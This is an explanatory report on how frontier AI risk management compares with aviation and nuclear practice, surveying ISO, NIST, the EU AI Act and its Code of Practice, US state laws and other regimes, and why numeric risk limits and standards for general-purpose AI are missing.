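# Immature risk management and missing quantitative benchmarks for frontier AI

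## What is risk management, and how do aviation and nuclear power use numbers in it?

Risk management means identifying what harm an activity could cause, judging how likely and how severe that harm would be, and reducing it to an acceptable level. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators have done this for decades, much of it using numbers. Companies that build the most capable AI systems started only recently and have few comparable numbers.

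General-purpose AI is AI that is trained on large amounts of data and can perform many different tasks. For example, one language model may translate a contract, write a program and answer a medical question. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, so the term refers to newer systems with each generation of models.

In safety work, risk means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish for people who write safety standards, defines it this way. ISO 31000, a guideline for organisations of all kinds, defines risk more broadly as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes opportunities as well as losses. The difference matters when one organisation takes a risk and someone else suffers the harm. If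 criminals use a company's model to lock a stranger's files, ISO 31000 covers the risk that a lawsuit poses to the company, while Guide 51 is concerned with the harm to the stranger.

### The five steps

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes the order of its steps from ISO 31000 and most of its safety content from Guide 51. The steps are planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that writes software well. Criminals could use it for ransomware attacks, in which they break into a firm's computers, encrypt the files and demand money for the key. Small firms are easy victims because they seldom employ security staff.

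Planning comes first. The developer writes down what the model is for, who is likely to use it, in what setting, and whose losses count. It also fixes the risk limit, the level of risk above which it will not go ahead. Standards call this a risk acceptance criterion, and some AI papers call it a risk threshold or risk tolerance. The order matters, since a developer that chooses its limit after seeing the results can choose one that the model happens to pass. Say the limit here is £5 million a year in added losses to small firms. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

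Identification means listing the possible sources of harm, the events that could follow, the safeguards already in place and the consequences if they fail. The source might be a model's skill at finding software flaws, and the event might be a gang using it to lock a dental practice's records. The safeguards are the model's refusals and the practice's own backups. If they fail, the practice pays a ransom or loses weeks of work. A list drawn up in advance can miss things, so *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls for testers to search for dangers outside any fixed list as well. It gives the example of a model that can read very long documents, which may help an attacker by using knowledge the attacker supplies, even if the model learned nothing dangerous in training.

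Analysis estimates the likelihood and severity of the risks the developer has identified. The FAIR framework from cybersecurity, which AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) recommends for AI, considers the attacker and the defence separately. For ransomware, an analyst would ask how many gangs there are and what they earn, and then how many small firms keep backups and install security updates. The analyst will tend to underestimate the likelihood if they overlook the criminals' incentives, and may overestimate the damage if they overlook everyday practical obstacles. If small firms already suffered 10,000 successful attacks a year at an average cost of £40,000, and an AI model would raise that number by 3 percent, it would add 300 attacks and £12 million in losses a year. Such figures would be much harder to find for a real model, and it may not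 be possible.

Evaluation compares the result with the limit. Twelve million is more than five, so the developer cannot release the model as it stands.

Mitigation is any measure that reduces the risk. The developer might train the model to refuse requests for attack code, and watch accounts for signs of criminal use. If these safeguards stop two thirds of the added attacks, 100 remain, at a cost of £4 million a year. This residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, is under the limit. ISO 31000 uses a broader term, "treatment", which also covers accepting a risk or passing it to someone else. A developer that bought insurance against lawsuits would have treated its own risk without reducing the risk to the dental practice. Ziosi and colleagues leave such options out for that reason.

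### One in a billion

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the numbers for large airliners in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance to manufacturers. The numbers apply to failure conditions, which are states of the aircraft, such as the loss of all flight controls, caused by one or more failures or errors. The FAA grades these conditions by severity and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each grade. This average is the number of times the condition is expected to occur over the working life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours they are expected to fly.

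| Severity of the failure condition | Typical effect | Highest allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | On the order of 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | On the order of 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | On the order of 1 in 10 million |
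| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 1 in a billion |

For failure conditions graded hazardous or catastrophic, "on the order of" means that the FAA may accept a calculated result up to three times the stated figure, because data on how often components fail are seldom precise. The regulation itself requires only that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable"; the number comes from guidance that has no force of law. Meeting the number is some evidence that a design is safe, but the FAA may still find that evidence insufficient.

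The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British civil aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. The allowance for all catastrophic system failures together was therefore one in ten million hours. Checking the sum of every hazard against that allowance proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

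10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system failures

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each failure condition

The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982. In its 1988 revision, *AC 25.1309-1A*, it again based the probability ranges on historical data about accidents and dangerous incidents.

Only the accident rate in this derivation came from the historical record. The tenth was a rough estimate, and the hundred was an assumption made for convenience. The figure gained its standing over the half-century since. The FAA has kept the values because aircraft designed under them, together with its other rules, have proved acceptably safe in service.

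The aviation limit for catastrophic failures applies to each failure condition separately. Campos and colleagues present it as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, equal to one in 114,155 years of continuous flight. But a hundred conditions, each at the limit, would add up to one catastrophe in about 1,140 years of flight, not counting accidents with other causes. The FAA states that its values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

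### What the aviation figure depends on

The British authority needed accident records to get a starting rate. The method also requires a machine that engineers can analyse component by component. They work backwards from a catastrophe to the combinations of component failures that could cause it, using a diagram called a fault tree, and multiply the probabilities of the failures in each combination. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic systems, each of which fails once in 100,000 flight hours, and losing both would be catastrophic. If the failures are independent, the chance of both in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in ten billion, which is well within the limit. But if both systems depend on one electrical supply that fails once in ten million hours, the chance of losing both through that failure alone is a hundred times the limit.

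Because such hidden links are easy to miss, the FAA does not rely on multiplying probabilities. It has a separate rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, almost regardless of how improbable that failure is. If the manufacturer cannot show that failures are independent of each other, the FAA counts them as a single failure.

The FAA does not try to quantify everything. It considers the probability of crew error infeasible to assess, so it asks specialists to check that pilots will notice a warning and have time to act on it. It exempts evacuation slides and emergency lighting from the probability requirement because evacuations vary too much for anyone to define the scenarios, and instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. Its definition of external events includes bird strikes and lightning but leaves out sabotage. This omission matters for the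 ransomware case, where the whole risk comes from people who intend harm and will change their methods when a safeguard stops them.

Software is the largest exception. Engineers can observe how fast a pump wears out, but a programming error is present in every copy from the first flight and has no effect until a particular input triggers it. The FAA acknowledges that testing every state of a complex system may be impossible. The aviation industry therefore assigns no failure probability to software and instead decides how rigorously it must be developed based on the harm a malfunction could do. The industry standard DO-178 has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. At the higher levels, developers must produce more evidence that they wrote down the right requirements and that the code meets them.

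Aviation, the usual model for quantitative safety, manages its software largely by controlling how people build it, an approach called development assurance. This offers only limited reassurance to AI developers who cannot put a probability on their models' failures. Development assurance depends on checking the product against a full set of requirements, and nobody has one for a system meant to do almost any task a user can describe.

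### Two levels of risk in nuclear power

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets numerical levels for the risk of death, whereas the FAA sets them for failures. Risk above ONR's upper level, the basic safety level, is unacceptable, and risk below it is tolerable under certain conditions. Below a lower level, inspectors stop pressing for improvements. ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) sets the two levels at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year for any individual's risk of death from radiation in an accident, on or off the site. For accidents at a site that would kill 100 people or more, at once or eventually, the levels are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

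These figures and the aviation figure have different units, so quoting them side by side can mislead. If all hundred failure conditions were exactly at the FAA's limit and every catastrophe killed everyone on board, a passenger who flew 100 hours a year would have roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of dying from a system failure. That is between ONR's two levels for an individual.

Between the levels, operators must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which in practice means taking further precautions unless they would be unreasonable. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014, the current edition) makes clear that this legal duty continues even below the lower level. Above the upper level, ONR considers shutting a plant down, but an older plant may keep running for a time if its operator has no practicable way to cut the risk at once and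 plans to do so soon.

As in aviation, the numbers are based on experience. ONR's levels derive from an older British framework for tolerable risk, which drew on actual industrial data, so ONR wants operators to compare them with realistic estimates rather than worst cases. For a complex plant, the estimate comes from probabilistic safety analysis, which combines fault trees with event trees, diagrams that trace the possible consequences of an initial fault.

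ONR does not rely heavily on the results. Its risk framework has no legal status and serves to direct inspectors' attention. In the 2014 edition, ONR puts good engineering practice ahead of numerical levels. Where the hazard (the capacity to cause harm) is high or the risk is poorly understood, inspectors may focus more on the hazard than on the probability of harm.

The levels are also open to dispute. ONR (2026), a consultation document, proposes to stop calling them "numerical targets" and promises to update the framework once a government panel has reported on how much nuclear risk is tolerable. The final principles are due by the end of 2026. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), published by the UK government, recommends that the government take over from individual regulators in defining the national standard.

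### Measurement, estimate and limit

A regulator who asks for "numbers" about an AI model could want a measurement, an estimate or a limit. A measurement records what the model does, such as the share of a set of computer break-in tasks it completes. An estimate gives the likelihood and size of a harm in the world, such as the 300 added attacks a year in the ransomware example. A limit, such as the £5 million, expresses how much harm people are willing to accept, so no experiment could produce it. In aviation, the corresponding numbers are a pump's observed failure rate, the calculated probability of a failure condition, and the limit of one in a billion.

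Campos and colleagues' proposal for AI separates the limit on risk from the measure of a model's ability. They want the limit stated as probability times severity per unit of time or, where severity is hard to measure, as a maximum yearly probability for a described event, such as a model enabling someone to damage critical infrastructure. To connect the limit with tests, they would ask specialists to estimate which security tasks a model must master before it raises a gang's chance of planting malicious software in a large company by ten percentage points. Given the limit and the model's measured ability, that estimate determines how well the safeguards have to work. A developer with only the test score can tell whether this year's model breaks into more computers than last year's, but not whether its safeguards should stop half of the added attacks or nearly all of them.

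## What do existing AI standards and laws require?

In the ransomware example, the developer estimated the added attacks and chose the £5 million limit itself. Existing AI standards and laws leave real developers in much the same position. Many call for tests of the model, fewer call for an estimate of the risk, and none of the main ones sets a limit comparable to aviation's one in a billion. Several laws contain figures for computing power, deaths or damage, but these determine which models and events a law covers, not how much risk is acceptable.

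Most of the instruments are also voluntary. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found in February that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn risk management practices into legal duties. Since then, New York and Illinois have completed laws, and the European Commission has gained the power to enforce the EU's.

### Voluntary standards

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 23894 in 2023 as guidance on applying ISO 31000 to AI. It consists of recommendations, so no auditor can certify a company against it. It follows the same steps as ISO 31000 and adds that an organisation should consider harm to individuals and society as well as to itself. Each organisation sets its own risk criteria and may analyse risk in numbers or in words.

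ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is a voluntary standard for management systems, which cover how an organisation runs all its processes, including risk management. A company that adopts the standard can get certification from an outside auditor, as Anthropic did in January 2025. The company must set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable AI risks, then assess its risks against them. The auditor checks that the criteria exist and that the company applies them, so a company with lax criteria can hold the same certificate as one with strict criteria.

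In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared risk management standards with the safety frameworks of five AI companies, which are published documents on how each company will assess and manage severe risks from its models. They credit the standards with practices that the companies often lack, such as justifying risk limits and connecting test results to the likelihood and severity of harm. But the AI standards predate general-purpose AI, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years. General standards such as ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly cover serious incident reporting, and risk management standards rarely provide for external stress-testing of products, which Ziosi and colleagues consider crucial for frontier AI.

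The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The measure function covers testing and tracking AI risks by quantitative or qualitative methods, but NIST acknowledges that experts do not agree on reliable ways to measure many of them. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so it sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable.

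NIST's 2024 Generative AI Profile applies its AI Risk Management Framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It covers 12 risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, and suggests about 200 actions. One is to set minimum thresholds that a system must meet before release, but the profile gives no values for them. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told NIST to revise the framework by removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, none of which concerns measurement. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies a defence against certain claims if they substantially comply with the profile.

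### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act is binding, and its strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk". This is roughly a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, including with simulated attacks, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the models secure. The Act defines risk much as Guide 51 does, but it does not require providers to quantify likelihood or severity, and it sets no limit on risk.

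These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the AI Omnibus. This package postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Those rules cover particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The package did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

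Article 55 is short, and most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Its Safety and Security chapter describes one way to comply with Article 55. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show compliance by other means. The Commission has confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose, but under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the main Chinese developers are not on the list.

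The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes the chapter's text and a statement by the experts who chaired the drafting. They wrote the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the duties on systemic risk. A signatory must go through four steps before it puts a model on the market.

**Identification.** Every signatory must consider four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
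- loss of human control over a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The developer must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and decide which of them are systemic. For each risk, it writes scenarios in whatever number and detail is "appropriate". The developer has to make judgements even where the Code describes a risk. For example, the Code describes cyber offence as "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including cases where a model makes them much easier for criminals to carry out. A developer could argue either way about whether 300 extra ransomware attacks on small firms would count.

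**Analysis.** The signatory gathers background information from sources such as incident databases and expert interviews, and tests the model. The tests must be at least "state of the art" and must include open-ended exploration for unexpected behaviour. The signatory then builds a risk model, which traces the pathways by which the AI model could lead to harm. The Code does not require a probability for each step of a pathway.

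The Code does require signatories to make an overall estimate of "the probability and severity of harm", but these estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". Its three examples of acceptable formats are a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair of verbal ratings, such as an unlikely event with a high impact, and a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros. The ransomware developer could satisfy the Code by reporting either 300 added attacks and £12 million in losses or "moderate".

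**Acceptance decision.** The signatory decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must use "risk tiers" that it defines itself. The tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and they must include at least one that the model has not reached. They may also take risk estimates into account, but this is optional. In practice, a tier is a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers set safeguards and is used in place of a risk limit. For ransomware, a tier might be the ability to break into a company's network without human help, whereas a risk limit would be a maximum for added losses per year.

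The signatory must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities, models can improve after testing and safeguards can fail. The Code requires only that this margin be "appropriate" and doesn't specify its size. It also calls for signatories to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far, and suggests expressing these forecasts as ranges of dates or probability distributions. So a company may have a numerical forecast of when its models will become more dangerous but only a verbal rating of the danger.

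**Mitigation.** The signatory may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment. The safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including when users try to trick the model into ignoring its training. The Code lists examples, such as filtering the training data and giving access only to vetted users, but doesn't state how often a safeguard may fail.

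The signatory reports all this to the AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report must contain the risk estimates, the full results of relevant tests, at least five randomly chosen samples from each test and "a detailed justification" for accepting the risk. It must also list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For its most capable models, the signatory must generally send an updated report at least every six months.

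### What the Code leaves to the developer

Almost all the numbers in the EU Code are deadlines. A signatory has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days if it contributed to a death. The closest the Code comes to a technical benchmark is in its rules on protecting models from theft. A company must be able to resist outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Engineers can design defenses against such a group and testers can imitate it, but the Code sets no equivalent benchmark for the risks that a model poses to other people.

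Suppose two companies have equally capable models, each of which completes 40 percent of a set of computer break-in tasks. One company sets its tier at 30 percent and must add safeguards before release, while the other sets its tier at 60 percent and releases the model as it is. Both can be following the Code, provided each can justify its tier. The AI Office may reject a justification, since the Act's duties are binding whatever the Code allows, but it has no figure of its own to compare the tiers with. And if one company rates the risk "moderate" and the other rates it "unlikely" with "high" impact, the Office cannot tell which company is accepting more risk.

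The Code's general terms do not settle the matter either. Its glossary defines "best practice" as what is "accepted amongst providers" of these models as the best way to assess and mitigate the risks. Signatories' tests and estimates must match the "state of the art", defined as the forefront of research and practice that goes beyond best practice. If no company estimates risk numerically, a company that describes it in words is not obviously behind.

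Signatories to the Code must set their tiers in advance, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards as critical. But this protection is limited, because signatories can later change the tiers, as long as they record how and why and give the AI Office the updated framework within five business days of approving it.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that many of the developer's choices are value judgements that look like technical ones. One of her examples comes from OpenAI's report on its model GPT-6 Astra. If a model refuses to attempt a dangerous task during testing, the result doesn't show whether it could have done it. OpenAI counted such refusals as successes, preferring to overestimate the model's ability rather than miss a danger. Martino Lena finds this choice defensible but objects that nothing obliged OpenAI to present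 it as a choice. Another company could count refusals as failures and report a lower score for the same behaviour.

The Code is more prescriptive about who makes such decisions. It gives companies an example of an arrangement that counts as sufficient, in which the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. Even this part has needed explanation, and in October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of how to interpret it, with a checklist for companies.

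### State laws in the US

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a "catastrophic risk". It must also describe how the developer assesses that risk, what safeguards it applies and how it takes national and international standards into account. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments. Developers set their own thresholds, and the law does not require them to express the thresholds or the risk in numbers.

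New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have set a qualitative limit by barring developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She aligned it with SB 53, which contains no such bar, and signed the amended version in March 2026. Under that version, large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their own frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The law also gives a new office in the state's financial regulator the power to make rules, so New York may be the most likely of the three states to ask for something more specific later.

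Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law largely modelled on the other two. It goes further in one respect, requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers don't need a framework or an audit until a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors will check whether companies comply "with their own standards" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so they will have fewer violations to find at a developer that commits to little.

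### South Korea, China and the G7

South Korea's framework act on AI took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout each model's life and submit the results to the science ministry. The act sets no risk limit. The ministry may specify how companies should carry out these duties. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

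China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national cybersecurity standards committee released in September 2025, is guidance without legal force. It covers many dangers, including loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. It proposes grading an AI system's risk by its setting, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The grades are verbal categories with no probability of harm attached. Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commit the state to strengthening the monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but set no figures either.

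The G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, through their Hiroshima process. Since February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run a reporting framework for it, in which companies answer a questionnaire and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round. One question covers how the organisation defines or classifies risks, including "unreasonable risks". A company can answer with a description of its procedures, and nobody has to check whether it is accurate.

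| Instrument | Is it binding? | Measurement or estimate required | Who sets the risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | No; guidance since 2023 | Recommends an estimate, in numbers or words | The organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No; companies can seek certification | Risk assessment by the company's own method | The organisation |
| NIST framework and Generative AI Profile | No; the profile offers a legal defence in Texas | Recommends measurement, by methods the organisation chooses | The organisation |
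| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Model tests and a risk assessment | Nobody; the Act is silent |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | No; one way to comply with Article 55 | Model tests and an estimate, in numbers or words | The developer, which must justify it to the AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | An assessment by the developer's own method | The developer, as capability thresholds |
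| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Similar to California | The developer |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, from January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Similar to California, with a yearly audit | The developer |
| South Korea, framework act | Yes, since January 2026; no fines at first | A risk assessment | Nobody; the act is silent |
| China, Governance Framework 2.0 | No; guidance since September 2025 | Recommends verbal risk grades | Nobody |
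| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | No; companies choose to report | A description of the company's methods | The organisation |

### The case for flexible rules

Legislators and drafters had reasons for leaving the numbers out. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in a bad rule, while one that waits may leave people exposed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way out. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. On this view, a numerical limit adopted in 2025 would have been a guess, but what the state learns from this process can inform stricter rules later.

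A fixed threshold in law can become outdated. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computing power. A handful of models exceeded that threshold when the Act passed. The experts who chaired the Code's drafting warned in 2025 that it could cover hundreds within a few years, many of them far from the frontier, and urged the Commission to update it. A requirement to use "state of the art" methods does not become outdated in the same way, because it becomes more demanding as methods improve.

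Martino Lena criticizes how much the Code leaves to companies, but she too thinks fixed safety standards may be the wrong target for a technology that moves so fast. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life where developers make value judgements. Companies would have to state what they decided at each point and on what principle. The Office would not dictate the answers, but it could see which companies were consistently out of line and ask why.

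Aviation's treatment of software somewhat supports the flexible approach, but aviation also shows that a flexible law can coexist with a fixed number. The FAA keeps its one-in-a-billion figure in guidance, which it can revise without changing the law.

The argument from rapid change is also much stronger for some numbers than for others. A set of break-in tasks that separates safe models from dangerous ones this year may be useless next year if every model can complete them all. Capability thresholds have a similar problem, because the harm an ability can do depends on how well the world has prepared for it. A limit on deaths or losses per year depends much less on the technology. The FAA has kept the same limit for catastrophic failures since 1982, while computers took over much of the work of flying.

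The Code accepts a one-word estimate of risk, such as "moderate". It could instead require the third format among its own examples, a range of probabilities with a range of damage, and still leave every company free to choose its methods and its limit. The ranges might be very wide at first, but the AI Office could compare them between companies and, in time, with the harm that actually occurred. It can't make either comparison with a word like "moderate". A defender of flexible rules could fairly object to setting limits now, because a limit is of little use until someone can estimate the risk well enough to compare with it, but that objection doesn't explain why the Code accepts one-word estimates.

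## Why are standards for general-purpose AI behind?

Standards bodies wrote the main AI standards for systems with one job, such as a program that screens job applicants. There are at least five possible reasons why they have not caught up with general-purpose models:

- The standards depend on a known intended use and a clear line between maker and user, and general-purpose models have neither.
- Committees take years to write a standard, while new models appear every few months.
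- Researchers disagree about methods.
- Companies hold the relevant knowledge and have commercial reasons not to share it or be bound by it.
- Governments disagree about aims.

The best evidence on slow committees comes from Europe, where the EU ordered a set of AI standards with a fixed deadline.

### Late standards in Europe

The EU AI Act states duties in general terms and leaves much of the technical detail to "harmonised standards". Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these at the European Commission's request. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks each standard against the Act and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard is then presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

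In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards by April 2025. They could not meet that date, and in 2025 the Commission made a new request with a deadline of August 2026, the month when the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply. In October 2025 the two bodies decided to save time by skipping the formal vote that national members normally hold after commenting on a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft with a positive result at the comment stage could now go straight to publication, and that the comments would wait for the next version. The two bodies called this "an exceptional and temporary measure".

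CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. It took effect on 14 October, about eighteen months after the original deadline, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* describes it as the first harmonised standard for quality management of high-risk AI. By then, the EU had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest. OpenAI went from GPT-4 to GPT-6 between the Commission's first request and this standard.

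Adam Leon Smith, who chairs an industry consortium on AI quality, attributes the delay to the complexity of the task, the standards bodies' limited resources and the size of the committee, which is one of the largest and most diverse in European standardisation. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international work. The committee's hundreds of experts argued about working methods and who could take part, and Smith thinks these disputes reflect a tension between meeting the deadline and reaching broad agreement on sound standards.

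Outsiders have also objected to how the committee works. The European Ombudsman recounts that one complainant questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on the committee. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Wider consultation would probably slow the committee further.

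However, JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's research centre, ties the standards to the Act's provisions for high-risk systems. They therefore affect a general-purpose model only indirectly, when someone builds it into a high-risk system. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament added one, according to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a note from the Parliament's research service, and it became law only in 2024, a year after the first request for standards. Neither request asked for a harmonised standard for the models themselves, and the Act lets providers rely on the Code of Practice until one exists.

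Slow committees explain why the standards for high-risk systems are late, but not why general-purpose models have no standard of their own. Independent experts wrote the Code in under a year, which suggests that writing rules for these models does not have to take three years. The experts were probably quick in part because they left the hardest choices, such as where to set the risk tiers, to the developers.

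### No intended use and no clear maker

Risk management under Guide 51 and NIST's framework starts with what a product is for. The maker of a program that ranks job applications can list who will use it and what could go wrong, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot, because customers decide what to use the model for after its release.

Several established techniques stop working without an intended use. Chemical engineers, for example, examine plants with hazard and operability studies. They apply a fixed set of words ("no", "more", "less") to each part of the process, such as the flow through a pipe, then ask what could cause each deviation and what would follow. This works because the designers specified how much should flow through the pipe. Nobody has specified the correct output of a language model for every request a user might type, so analysts often have no baseline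 for identifying deviations. Ziosi and colleagues find that such methods, which engineers developed for bounded and predictable systems, are difficult to apply to general-purpose models.

The line between maker and user is also unclear. ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that each organisation work out its role, for example as a producer, provider or customer. Suppose a software firm takes a developer's model, trains it further on its own data, connects it to email and sells it to a dental practice. The firm is then both a customer and a maker. The developer tested the model without the email connection, the firm knows little about how the developer trained it, and the practice cannot inspect either company's work. Ziosi and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to list what such a product depends on or to divide responsibility for it.

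This explains why the older standards do not fit, but new ones could take a different approach. The EU Code largely avoids the question of intended use by starting from four kinds of harm, such as large-scale cyberattacks, and working back to the model. To do that, a developer must infer likely harm from a model's abilities, and researchers have not agreed on how.

### Disagreement about methods

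A measurement standard usually records a method that different laboratories already use with similar results. AI testing has not reached that stage. If one laboratory gives a model a single attempt at each hacking task and another gives it ten, the second will tend to report a higher score. Small changes in a task's wording can also change the result. A committee writing a standard today would have to choose among such methods with little evidence about which is best.

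AI safety evaluation has changed less than the models have. In July 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading AI developers, called the measurement science of AI safety "still relatively immature" in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* and found little scientific consensus to draw on. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still reported a shortage of high-quality tests in wide use and large differences in rigour and reproducibility.

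Experts agree on many principles. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), whose steering committee includes academics, a Singaporean official and a member of the Frontier Model Forum, comes with a report on managing the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The report sets out ten principles, including that an agent should have no more access than it needs and that people should be able to interrupt it. A standards body could adopt principles like these now. A numerical benchmark would also require agreement on how to measure whether an agent can be interrupted and how often it may fail to stop.

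### What companies know and others do not

Researchers might agree sooner if they had more access to what developers know about how they trained a model, what their internal tests found and how customers use it. Some developers publish usage summaries, but Ziosi and colleagues describe disclosure as limited overall. They also cite evidence that outside testers who see only a model's outputs detect fewer risks than those with deeper access.

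Governments often have to ask companies for access to their models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested frontier models since 2023, has no legal power to make companies share them and relies on their goodwill, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this lack of power among ten gaps in the UK's approach.

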